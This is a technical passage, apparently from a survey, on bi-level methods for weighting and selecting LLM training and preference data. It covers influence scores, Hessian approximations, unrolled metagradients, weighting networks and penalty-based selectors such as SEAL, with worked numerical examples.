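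With reinforcement learning, the preference pairs enter the reward model's loss but not the language model's, so there is no language-model gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ to put in the formula. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, instead score each pair by its effect on the reward model. This is a reasonable substitute, but it misses effects of the reinforcement learning itself, such as the language model finding responses that the reward model overrates. They also argue that the formula is theoretically sound because the SFT, reward-model and DPO losses are convex. These losses are convex in the log-probabilities or rewards the network outputs, but generally not in the network's parameters, and $H$ describes curvature in the parameters.

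### The score for unlearning one text

The inverse Hessian disappears in a special case that Feng and colleagues use to study unlearning. The inner problem contains a single bad text $x$:

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \; w \log \pi_\theta(x) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

The second term, which keeps the parameters near $\theta_0$, is a ridge term. The Hessian of the whole expression is $w \nabla^2 \log \pi_\theta(x) + 2\lambda I$. At zero weight there is no unlearning, so $\theta^* = \theta_0$, and only the ridge term has any curvature. Then $H = 2\lambda I$, its inverse is $I/(2\lambda)$, and the score for an outer objective $J$ that should go up is

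$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, \nabla J(\theta_0)^\top \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(x).$$

Feng and colleagues omit $\lambda$ from their proof, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so their result has the factor $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. They also use $\lambda = 1$ in their experiments. Changing $\lambda$ rescales all the scores equally, so it does not change the ranking. It does change the predicted size of a change, which doubles when $\lambda$ is halved.

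Unlearning a text helps if making that text more probable would lower $J$. Many bad responses contain some good sentences, and unlearning lowers the probability of those too. Because $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ is a sum over tokens, so is the score, and the contributions of the good parts can outweigh those of the bad. Consistent with this, when Feng and colleagues unlearned groups of texts from a safety dataset, most groups in which over 60% of the tokens had below-average reward improved alignment, and most of the others worsened it.

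They assume the Hessian of the log-probability has no negative curvature. This looks wrong, because in the simplest classifiers the log-probability curves downwards everywhere. The assumption does no harm at zero weight, but at larger weights the negative curvature cancels some of the ridge term's curvature, so unlearning can move the model further than the score predicts.

### The gradient of a reward on sampled text

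In this method, $J$ is the expected reward of text that the model itself generates. Its gradient needs a separate calculation because a sampled response is a string of discrete tokens. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the string unchanged and occasionally switches a token, so we can't differentiate the reward of one sampled string in the ordinary way.

The expected reward does have a gradient, because the probability of each response varies smoothly with $\theta$. For one prompt,

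$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Using $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average, so it can be estimated by sampling. The model generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the estimate is the average of their log-probability gradients, each multiplied by the reward for that response. In reinforcement learning, this identity is called the policy gradient.

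The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a model with one parameter gives a safe answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.8$ and an unsafe one otherwise, with rewards of 11 and 10. The true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.16$. A safe sample contributes $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$ and an unsafe one $10 \times (-0.8) = -8$. Weighted by probability, these contributions average 0.16, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is zero. With $b$ set to the mean reward of 10.8, the contributions become 0.04 and 0.64, and the standard deviation drops to 0.24. Estimating the gradient to within about 10% then takes around 225 samples instead of about 65,000.

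Putting this gradient into the unlearning score gives

$$-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[(r(y) - b)\; \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y)^\top \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(x)\Big],$$

with the prompt left out of the notation. The dot product measures how much a change that makes the bad text $x$ less probable also makes the response $y$ less probable. So unlearning a text raises the expected reward when the responses that become rarer along with it mostly have below-average rewards.

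### A worked example

A model with two parameters is small enough to compare the scores with the truth. The model starts at $(0,0)$, and the inner problem is to minimise the weighted losses plus $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, the squared distance from the start. The outer objective, which should go up, is $J = \theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2$. There are three samples:

- A has the loss $(\theta_1 - 1)^2$.
- B has the loss $(\theta_2 - 1)^2$.
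- C has the loss $\theta_1 - \theta_2$.

With all the weights at zero, $\theta^* = (0,0)$ and $H = 2I$, as in the unlearning case with $\lambda = 1$. The gradient of $J$ there is $(1, 0.5)$ and the gradient of A's loss is $(-2, 0)$, so A's score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 0) = 1$. The other scores follow the same way.

| Sample | Gradient at (0,0) | Score | True change in $J$ at weight 0.1 | True change in $J$ at weight 1 |
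|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, −2) | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
| C | (1, −1) | −0.25 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

Solving the inner problem gives the true changes. For A at weight $w$, minimising $w(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \theta_1^2$ gives $\theta_1 = w/(1+w)$, while $\theta_2$ stays at zero. The score predicts a change of 0.1 at weight 0.1, where the true change is 0.091, and a change of 1 at weight 1, where the true change is 0.5.

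The score is the slope of a curve at one point, and the curve bends because A's loss has curvature. As $\theta_1$ approaches 1, A's gradient shrinks and the sum of curvatures grows, so each further increase in weight has less effect. C's loss is linear, so its score is exact at any weight. Koh and Liang also noted that such scores are local, and left larger changes to the data as an open question. Removing one pair from a pool of 209,000 changes the weights very little, so the error should be small, but dropping half the pool is a much bigger change. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring a text's impact by setting the weight to 1 in their formula. This is fine for ranking single texts but, as in the example, the resulting number can be twice the true change.

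### Redundant samples

Suppose the pool contains a second copy of A. Each copy has a score of 1, so the predicted effect of adding both at weight 1 is 2. The true effect is the same as adding one copy at weight 2, which raises $J$ by $2/3$ (about 0.667). Even the true effects of the single samples do not add up, because the first copy raises $J$ by 0.5 and the second by about 0.167. The effects of A and B do add up, because the two samples act on different parameters. Together they raise $J$ by $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$.

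This affects which samples are selected. If there is room for two samples at weight 1, ranking by the original scores picks both copies of A and reaches 0.667, although A and B together would reach 0.75. Rescoring after adding the first copy fixes the mistake. The model is then at $\theta_1 = 0.5$, where A's gradient has halved to $-1$ and the curvature in that direction has doubled to 4, so the second copy scores 0.25 while B still scores 0.5. The unlearning method that Feng and colleagues built on the score recomputes the scores in each round.

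Summing the scores of redundant samples leads to the opposite error. With both copies of A in the training data, each has a score of 0.111, so the predicted loss from removing both is 0.222, but the true loss is 0.667. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives a correction for identical copies, which divides the sum of their scores by $1 - q$, where $q$ is the removed copies' share of the total curvature in their direction. The two copies supply 4 of the 6 units of curvature, so $q = 2/3$, and $0.222 / (1 - 2/3)$ gives the correct 0.667. The correction is exact here because the losses are quadratic. If the forty Canberra pairs supplied 95% of the curvature in their direction, removing all of them would have 20 times the effect predicted by the sum of their scores.

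Despite such errors in size, summed scores can still rank groups accurately. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets, then removed groups of similar samples that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. For each dataset, they compared the summed scores of 1,700 groups with the results of retraining. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums usually underestimated the effect. They could not fully explain this agreement, and they constructed artificial data on which the summed score and a more accurate estimate had opposite signs. They also left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

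## Approximating the curvature and differentiating through training

A sample's score contains the inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute for a large language model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting this one would take about $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations, or 16 million years on a GPU that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second.

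The score uses the inverse only through the product $z = H^{-1}\nabla F$, a vector with 8 billion entries. We can approximate this product or differentiate through the training steps, which needs no inverse. Either method can provide the signal for training a network that predicts sample weights. Penalty methods also avoid the inverse, by solving both levels together.

### Solving for one vector

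The vector $z$ is the solution of $Hz = \nabla F$. Software can multiply $H$ by any vector without ever forming $H$, at a cost similar to that of computing a gradient. Iterative solvers need only these products. The simplest one starts at $z_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,(H z_k - \nabla F),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. After $K$ steps the result is a truncated series for the inverse:

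$$z_K = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \eta H)^k\, \nabla F.$$

LiSSA, a widely used version, estimates each product from a random batch of samples.

If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\nabla F$ has size 1 in both, the correct answers are 0.01 and 1. The iteration converges only if the step size is below 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the first step gives 0.01 in both directions, which is exact for the steep one but only 1% of the correct value for the flat one. The flat direction reaches 3% after three steps and 90% after about 230. A solver that stops early therefore gives too small an answer in flat directions, where training moves the model furthest.

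The method of conjugate gradients uses its earlier steps to choose each new one, and would solve this example exactly in two steps. But a real Hessian has many different curvatures. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that conjugate gradients and LiSSA both approach the exact answer but often need thousands of steps to do well.

The compute needed for the solve is less of a problem for data selection than for other uses of influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces many separate model outputs back to the training data, and each output needs its own solve. With a single outer objective, one solve is enough for the whole pool, and scoring 209,000 preference pairs takes 209,000 gradients anyway. But a method that rescores the pool after every change in the weights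 has to repeat the solve each time.

### Kronecker factors

We can replace the true Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. The most developed version, EK-FAC, makes several simplifications, each of which discards different information about the curvature.

It first drops part of the curvature. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices, $H = G + R$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, while $R$ contains the curvature of the network itself. For a preference pair under DPO, if we treat the margin $m$ as the output, the pair contributes

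$$\beta^2 \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\, \Delta g\, \Delta g^\top$$

to $G$, where $\Delta g$ is the chosen-minus-rejected gradient. This needs only first derivatives. The pair's contribution to $R$ has the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. Dropping $R$ is therefore fairly safe once the model has learned the pairs, but riskier if the pool has many labels that the model still disagrees with.

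The next simplification ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix and the blocks can be inverted separately. The blocks are still far too big. A layer that multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, so its block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds each block from two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For the layer above, this requires storing 34 million numbers. Inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of the whole block. The approximation would be exact if inputs and gradients were statistically independent, but an unusual input often produces an unusually large error. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's principal directions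 and remeasures the curvature along each one.

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy each simplification loses, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data to compare the predicted effects with the real ones. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix generally gave the best scores, followed by separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

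Which approximation lost the most accuracy depended on how long training had lasted. In an eight-layer network after 10 passes through the data, dropping $R$ caused 72% of the accuracy lost between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes it caused only 5%, and ignoring curvature between layers caused 47%. Fine-tuning usually makes just a few passes, so dropping $R$ could also cause much of the loss there. The 72% figure may overstate the problem, though, because these networks started from random parameters and fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts text well.

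Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA, with the inverse step orders of magnitude faster. They covered only the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network between the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) suggests how much that omission reduces accuracy. On a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in these layers, EK-FAC had an accuracy of 0.61 with the attention layers and 0.52 without them. A competing method, which keeps only the directions of greatest curvature, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of samples. The poor estimates make sense, since the inverse is largest in the directions this method discards.

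### Adapters and random projection

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters. They freeze the original weight matrices, add the product of two thin matrices to each one, and train only the thin matrices. With a rank of 16, the 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If the real training run uses adapters, restricting the gradients to the adapter parameters discards nothing, because the other parameters stay fixed. If the run will update the whole model, the scores miss any effect the adapters cannot express.

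Min and colleagues used adapters for their 8-billion-parameter reward model, which left 42 million trainable parameters. The Hessian for these still has $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ entries, so they used an approximation called DataInf:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{d} \Big( I - \frac{v_d v_d^\top}{\lambda + v_d^\top v_d} \Big),$$

where $v_d$ is the gradient of training sample $d$, $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is a damping constant. DataInf first approximates the curvature with the average of $v_d v_d^\top + \lambda I$. It then averages the inverses of these terms, although the correct order is to average first and invert afterwards. The result needs no matrix at all, only dot products between gradients.

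Swapping the order can lose most of the curvature. The fractions inside the sum, averaged over the samples, have a total size of at most 1 across all directions. Suppose each gradient has a squared length of 100, the gradients are spread evenly over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The curvature in each of those directions is 1, so the true damped inverse there is $1/1.1 = 0.91$, while DataInf gives 9.9. Both give 10 in every other direction. Unless the samples' gradients share a few dominant directions, DataInf applies almost no curvature correction.

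Storage is the other difficulty, because one adapter gradient takes 160 MB and 15,000 of them take 2.4 TB. Min and colleagues shrank each gradient to 256 KB by shuffling its entries, applying a random projection and summing the results within about 65,000 equal bins. The whole set then took less than 4 GB, and computing influence was 2.5 times as fast as with earlier methods.

This kind of compression roughly preserves dot products. With 65,000 bins, the typical error is about 0.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is negligible for gradients that point in similar directions. But if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.01, that error is 40% of the true value. Projection is therefore better at finding the most influential samples than at ordering the many samples with scores near zero.

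### Replacing the Hessian with the identity

The cheapest option is to treat every direction as equally curved. With the identity matrix in place of $H$, the score becomes a gradient dot product:

$$s_i \approx -\nabla F^\top \nabla \ell_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues scored preference pairs this way. Other methods for preference pairs go further and replace the gradients with quantities from a forward pass.

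The identity is exact up to a constant factor for unlearning at zero weight, but it is an assumption at other weights. In part of their theoretical analysis, Feng and colleagues assume that the Hessian of the unlearning losses is approximately zero. They support this by noting that most eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian (the curvatures along its principal directions) are close to zero, and that networks with ReLU activations are piecewise linear.

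Under the Gauss–Newton approximation to DPO, each pair adds curvature along a single direction, $\Delta g$. A pool of 15,000 pairs can therefore curve the loss in at most 15,000 directions. In an 8-billion-parameter model, more than 99.999% of the eigenvalues would be exactly zero, whatever the data contained. But each pair's gradient points along its own $\Delta g$, the same direction in which the pair adds curvature, so the flat directions may have little effect on the scores.

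The assumption also can't be taken literally, because a matrix of zeros has no inverse. The ridge term $2\lambda I$ makes the inverse exist, and the identity is a good substitute if the curvature of the losses is small compared with $2\lambda$ in the directions that matter. Counting eigenvalues near zero does not test this condition. Feng and colleagues' formula for choosing texts keeps both the curvature and the ridge term inside the inverse.

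The argument from piecewise linearity is wrong because a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, while the Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Hong and colleagues give a two-layer example, $u = w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. The second derivatives with respect to $w_1$ alone and $w_2$ alone are zero, but the mixed derivative is $x$ whenever the unit is active, because the effect of changing one layer depends on the other. Even if the network were linear in its parameters, the loss applied to its output would still be curved. The Llama and Qwen models that Feng and colleagues trained also use smooth activations instead of ReLU.

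When curvature differs between directions, the dot product can have the wrong sign. Suppose the curvatures are 100 and 1, as before, and $\nabla F = (-1, -1)$, so that raising either parameter improves alignment. A sample with gradient $(-10, 5)$ pushes the first parameter up and the second down. Its dot-product score is $-(10 - 5) = -5$, which would make the sample helpful. Its true score is $-(10/100 - 5/1) = 4.9$, so the sample is harmful, because the first parameter rises only slightly while the second falls a long way.

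Adding a damping term $\lambda I$ to the Hessian changes the score gradually, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches that of using the identity, up to scale. In this example, the sample looks harmful for $\lambda$ below 98 and helpful above it. Two papers that both use "the inverse Hessian" can therefore reach different conclusions about a sample just because they chose different damping constants.

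### Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula assumes that training has converged. An alternative is to treat the training run as one long calculation and differentiate that. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta_t).$$

Differentiating with respect to one weight gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial w_i} = (I - \alpha H_t)\, \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial w_i} - \alpha \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t),$$

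where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the weighted loss at step $t$. The last term is the sample's push at this step. The term before it carries forward the pushes from earlier steps, which shrink in steep directions and persist in flat ones. If the gradient and Hessian stayed constant, the pushes would add up to the truncated series again, and after enough steps to $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. In a real run they change, and this method, called unrolling, follows the changes.

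Software computes the derivative by working backwards from $F$, which gives the scores of all $N$ samples in one sweep but can require too much memory. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a toy digit classifier. Software can instead store only the state of training after each step and recompute the rest. But for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the usual optimiser, Adam, each state consists of the parameters and two running averages, which take 96 GB at four bytes per number. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore need 96 TB.

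Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores only some of the states. When the backward sweep reaches a missing one, REPLAY regenerates it by restarting training from the nearest earlier stored state. This works only if the run is exactly repeatable. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments, then splits each segment again, and so on. For $T$ steps it stores about $k \log_k T$ states and runs the training steps $1 + \log_k T$ times in total. With 1,024 steps and $k = 4$, it stores about 20 states and runs six times the original number of training steps, plus the computation needed to differentiate each step. REPLAY computes the exact hypergradient of the run, which Engstrom and colleagues call a metagradient.

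Even when computed exactly, metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help with standard training procedures, because a tiny change in the data could alter the final model abruptly. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure to make the outcome vary more smoothly. For an image classifier, the most important changes were moving the normalisation layers and scaling down the network's final output, which slightly reduced accuracy.

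They then used metagradients to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with adapters. The method starts from a random selection and gives every sample a tiny extra weight at one training step. It traces the effect of each weight to the end of the run, then adds or removes copies of some samples depending on the sign of that effect. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5%, compared with 41.2% for training on all the data and 41.8% for LESS, an earlier gradient-based selection method. On a set of reasoning tasks, metagradient selection scored 36.7% and both alternatives scored 35.2%. These are small gains for a method that needs so much compute. It also showed signs of overfitting, as might be expected when 270,679 adjustable counts are fitted to a handful of target examples.

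### Looking one step ahead

Differentiating through a single step is far cheaper. Ren and colleagues weighted their noisy image data this way. At each training step, they worked out how a small weight on each sample in the batch would change the trusted loss after one update. They set the weight to zero if the sample would raise that loss, and otherwise made it proportional to the predicted improvement. For one update from the current parameters,

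$$\frac{\partial F(\theta_{t+1})}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\, \nabla F(\theta_{t+1})^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

This is the gradient dot product times the learning rate when the weights are very small, because $\theta_{t+1}$ is then almost $\theta_t$. Looking one step ahead is therefore the same approximation as replacing the Hessian with the identity.

A short horizon gives misleading scores when a sample's effect builds up slowly. The earlier sample with gradient $(-10, 5)$, applied at every step with a learning rate of 0.01, has a helpful score of $-0.05$ after one step. By then the steep first parameter has moved as far as it will, but the flat second one keeps drifting the wrong way. After two steps the score is almost zero, after three it is harmful at $+0.05$, and in the long run it reaches 4.9.

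A sample may also help only in combination with others. Suppose the outer objective is $F = (ab - 1)^2$, the model starts at $a = b = 0$, and the pool has two samples with losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(b-1)^2$. Training on both reaches $a = b = 1$, where $F$ is at its minimum of zero. But $\nabla F$ is zero at the start, so both samples have a one-step score of zero. Similarly, in safety training, a sample that teaches a model the trade name of a nerve agent may not improve its performance on a trusted set of refusals until other samples have taught it to refuse requests for nerve agents.

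Recomputing the scores during training helps in the second case, because $\nabla F$ is no longer zero once $a$ and $b$ have moved, but not in the first, where the dot product has the same wrong sign at every step.

### Networks that output weights

Learning a separate weight for each sample means repeating the calculation whenever new data is added. A weighting network avoids this by learning to map a sample to its weight, so it can score samples that were not part of the bi-level problem. Meta-Weight-Net (Shu et al., 2019), an early version for image classification, is a tiny network that takes only a sample's current loss as input and is trained by looking one step ahead. A difficult but correctly labelled sample can have the same loss as a mislabelled one, and Meta-Weight-Net then gives both the same weight, whereas later networks take the text itself as input.

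Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, trained a 370-million-parameter weighting network called DWM. It takes eight samples at once and weights each one based on the other seven as well, so in principle it can give duplicates less weight. DWM is again trained using the one-step derivative, here taken with respect to the network's parameters. They split a language model's training into five stages and updated DWM between stages, because the most useful data changes as the model learns.

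With 30 billion tokens of randomly chosen text, DWM raised a 370-million-parameter model's average accuracy on nine tasks from 45.1% to 46.4% when each prompt included two worked examples. Yu and colleagues then used the same weighting network, without further training, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the benefit was small and uneven. Average accuracy rose from 47.6% to 48.7%, for about 9% more computation. Training on twice as much random text gave 51.4%, for roughly twice the computation. On two datasets that other methods had already filtered, the larger model gained 0.7 points on one and nothing on the other.

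Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, criticise methods that judge a sample by a single update. They instead solve the two-level problem on a much smaller proxy model, with 31 million parameters for a 410-million-parameter target and 160 million for a 1-billion-parameter target. An extra term in the inner problem keeps the proxy's predictions close to the target's. A score network about the same size as the proxy sets the sample weights. To update this network, they estimate the inverse-Hessian product with three steps of the iterative solver described earlier. Unless each solve starts from the previous answer, three steps correct little of the error in flat directions. But the proxy also trains on the weighted data for thousands of steps, so its state reflects earlier sample weights.

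After each round, the score network rates a new part of the pool, and the target trains on the top 20%. The 1-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 47.9% on nine tasks, compared with 46.4% for random data and 47.5% for MATES, a one-step method. The 410-million-parameter model reached 45.9%, compared with 44.5% for random data and 45.7% for MATES. Based on the standard errors that Hao and colleagues report for each task, the standard error of a nine-task average is about 0.45 points, so the advantage over random data is fairly convincing, but the advantage over MATES at these sizes is not. The advantage over MATES was larger, at 1.4 points, for a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on data chosen for a smaller model. Removing the term that ties the proxy to the target lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points, so the choice of proxy affects accuracy about as much as using this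 method instead of random data.

BLISS needs little computation because its proxy is small. At the 1-billion-parameter scale, solving the two-level problem took 1.3% of the total computation, and rating the pool took 7.8%. However, BLISS had higher peak memory use than MATES.

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained a 50-million-parameter rating network by differentiating through two updates of 400-million-parameter models. They tried one, four and eight updates as well, and found that two worked about as well as four or eight. This is some evidence that short horizons are good enough, though even eight updates are a tiny part of a training run. They used eight of the 400-million-parameter models at once and restarted them periodically, so the ratings reflect different stages of training.

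The benefit depended heavily on how clean the data already was. Discarding 75% of the Pile, which is lightly filtered, gave the best results. For C4, which had already been strictly filtered, discarding 10% worked best and the gains were minor. Across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures, 73 of 84 results improved. At most, filtering cut the computation a 1-billion-parameter model needed to match training on unfiltered data by a net 46.6%. That figure excludes training the rating network, which took 58.4% as much computation as training one such model, so the method saves computation overall only when several models, or much larger ones, use the filtered data.

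DWM, BLISS and DataRater were all tested on pretraining, not alignment. Their outer objectives measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and none of the experiments used preference pairs or measured safety. The text that DataRater rated lowest included scanning errors, broken character encodings and long tables of numbers, which a small network can recognise without much factual knowledge. A wrong preference label is harder to detect. To give a low weight to the pair that recommends ibuprofen for a dog, a weighting network would need to have learned that the drug is poisonous to dogs. The low-rated text also included languages other than English, which were rare in the Pile. An alignment team would need to check that a similar network does not discard rare but important safety examples.

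### Costs compared

The table leaves out how closely each method's scores match the results of retraining. "Gradient per sample" means one gradient for each sample in the pool.

| Method | Computation | Memory | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients or truncated series | Often thousands of Hessian products per solve, plus a gradient per sample | A few vectors the size of the model | Part of the effect in flat directions, if stopped early |
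| EK-FAC | Fitting the factors once, plus a gradient per sample | Two small matrices per layer and one number per parameter | Curvature between layers and of the network itself |
| DataInf with adapters and projection | A gradient per sample, then fast dot products | 256 KB per sample | Most curvature, unless gradients share a few directions; small dot products become noisy |
| Identity matrix | A gradient per sample | One stored gradient of $F$ | All differences in curvature |
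| REPLAY | $1 + \log_k T$ times the training steps, plus differentiation | About $k \log_k T$ training states | Nothing in the derivative, but it holds only for small changes in weight |
| One-step lookahead | A trusted-set gradient and dot products at every step | About one extra copy of the model | Everything after the next update |
| DWM | About 9% extra for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, after training the network | A 370-million-parameter network | Everything after the next update |
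| BLISS | About 11% on top of pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model | Proxy and score networks; higher peak than MATES | Differences between proxy and target |
| DataRater | 58.4% of one 1-billion-parameter training run, plus rating the data | Eight 400-million-parameter models during its training | Everything after two updates |

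## Learning all the weights at once with penalty methods

Penalty methods train the model and adjust the data weights at the same time, adding a penalty to the outer objective whenever the model does not solve the inner problem. They need neither an approximation of the curvature nor derivatives through the training steps.

### From two levels to one

Write $L(w,\theta) = \sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)$ for the weighted training loss. The penalised problem is

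$$\min_{w,\,\theta} \; F(\theta) + \gamma \Big[ L(w,\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L(w,\theta') \Big].$$

The bracket is the gap between the model's weighted loss and the lowest loss any model could reach with the same weights. It is zero when $\theta$ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise. When the penalty constant $\gamma$ is large, moving $\theta$ away from the inner solution adds more to the penalty than it improves $F$, so the penalised problem and the two-level problem have nearly the same solutions.

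Computing the gap takes two models. The main model $\theta$ trains on the trusted set and the weighted pool together, while an auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ trains on the weighted pool alone and supplies the minimum. The derivative with respect to one weight is then

$$\gamma\,\big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big].$$

Changing $w_i$ also moves $\hat\theta$, but this has no first-order effect because the loss is flat at its minimum (Danskin's theorem). Updating a weight therefore requires only two loss values, and training the two models requires only ordinary gradients, so the method needs no second derivatives.

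The curvature still has its effect, through the distance between the two models. For large $\gamma$ the main model settles at about $\hat\theta - \tfrac{1}{\gamma}H^{-1}\nabla F$, where the pull of the trusted set balances the resistance of the pool. Substituting this into the derivative gives

$$\gamma\,\big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\hat\theta)\big] \approx -\nabla F^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i = s_i,$$

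which is the influence score. The penalty method nudges a trained model towards the trusted set and measures how much each sample's loss changes.

The earlier one-parameter example shows how the accuracy of the approximation depends on $\gamma$. The pool losses are $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$, and the trusted loss is $(\theta-1)^2$. With equal weights, the auxiliary model has $\theta = 0$ and the exact scores are $-2$ and $2$. With $\gamma = 100$, the main model has $\theta = 0.0099$ and the estimated scores are $-1.97$ and $1.99$. With $\gamma = 1$, the main model has $\theta = 0.5$ and the estimates are $-0.75$ and $1.25$, which have the right signs but the wrong magnitudes.

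### Choosing the penalty

Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023), in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method*, worked out how large the penalty has to be. In their simplest example, the outer problem is to minimise $y$ and the inner problem is to minimise $y^2$. The correct solution is 0, but a penalty with weight $\gamma$ gives $-1/(2\gamma)$, which is $-0.005$ for $\gamma = 100$ and $-5$ for $\gamma = 0.1$. The inner gap is $1/(4\gamma^2)$, so making it 100 times smaller takes a penalty ten times as large.

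Their results assume that the squared gradient of the inner loss is at least proportional to how far the loss is above its minimum. This rules out getting stuck at a poor solution without requiring the loss to be convex. Some very large networks appear to satisfy this condition.

The squared gradient of the inner loss is also zero at a solution, but differentiating it takes second derivatives, and using it as the penalty can create false solutions. Shen, Xiao and Chen give an example with the inner loss $y^2 + 2\sin^2 y$, whose only minimum is at 0. When the outer objective is $\sin^2(y - 2\pi/3)$, the problem with the squared-gradient penalty has a local solution at $2\pi/3$ however large the penalty is. Gradient descent can get stuck there, while their method, which penalises the loss gap instead, reached 0.

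Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Value Functions* that a large penalty from the start also slows convergence if the model and the weights change together, because the penalised objective gets steeper as $\gamma$ grows. A common remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it during training.

Avoiding second derivatives also increases the number of steps. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, proved that when gradients are noisy, the number of gradient evaluations needed to bring the slope of the outer objective down to $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-6}$ under standard smoothness assumptions, compared with $\epsilon^{-4}$ when second derivatives are used. Halving $\epsilon$ then takes 64 times as many evaluations instead of 16. These are worst-case rates for strongly convex inner problems, so they give little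 indication of how long fine-tuning a language model takes.

### How SEAL trains its selector

In SEAL, Shen and colleagues write the penalised objective as $(1-\gamma)F$ plus $\gamma$ times the gap, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This corresponds to a penalty constant of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in the earlier form. Both models start as copies of the same safety-aligned model, and the weights are a softmax of free numbers $\omega$. Each training step has four parts:

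1. Draw one trusted sample and one pool sample $j$.
2. Update the main model with $(1-\gamma)$ times the trusted sample's gradient plus $\gamma w_j$ times the pool sample's gradient.
3. Update the auxiliary model with $w_j$ times the pool sample's gradient.
4. Change $\omega$ by $-\alpha\,[\ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j(\hat\theta)]\,\nabla_\omega w_j$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The two models' training differs mainly in the trusted data. If the main model fits a pool sample worse than the auxiliary model does, learning the trusted data has probably made that sample harder to fit, so its weight falls. If the main model fits it better, its weight rises.

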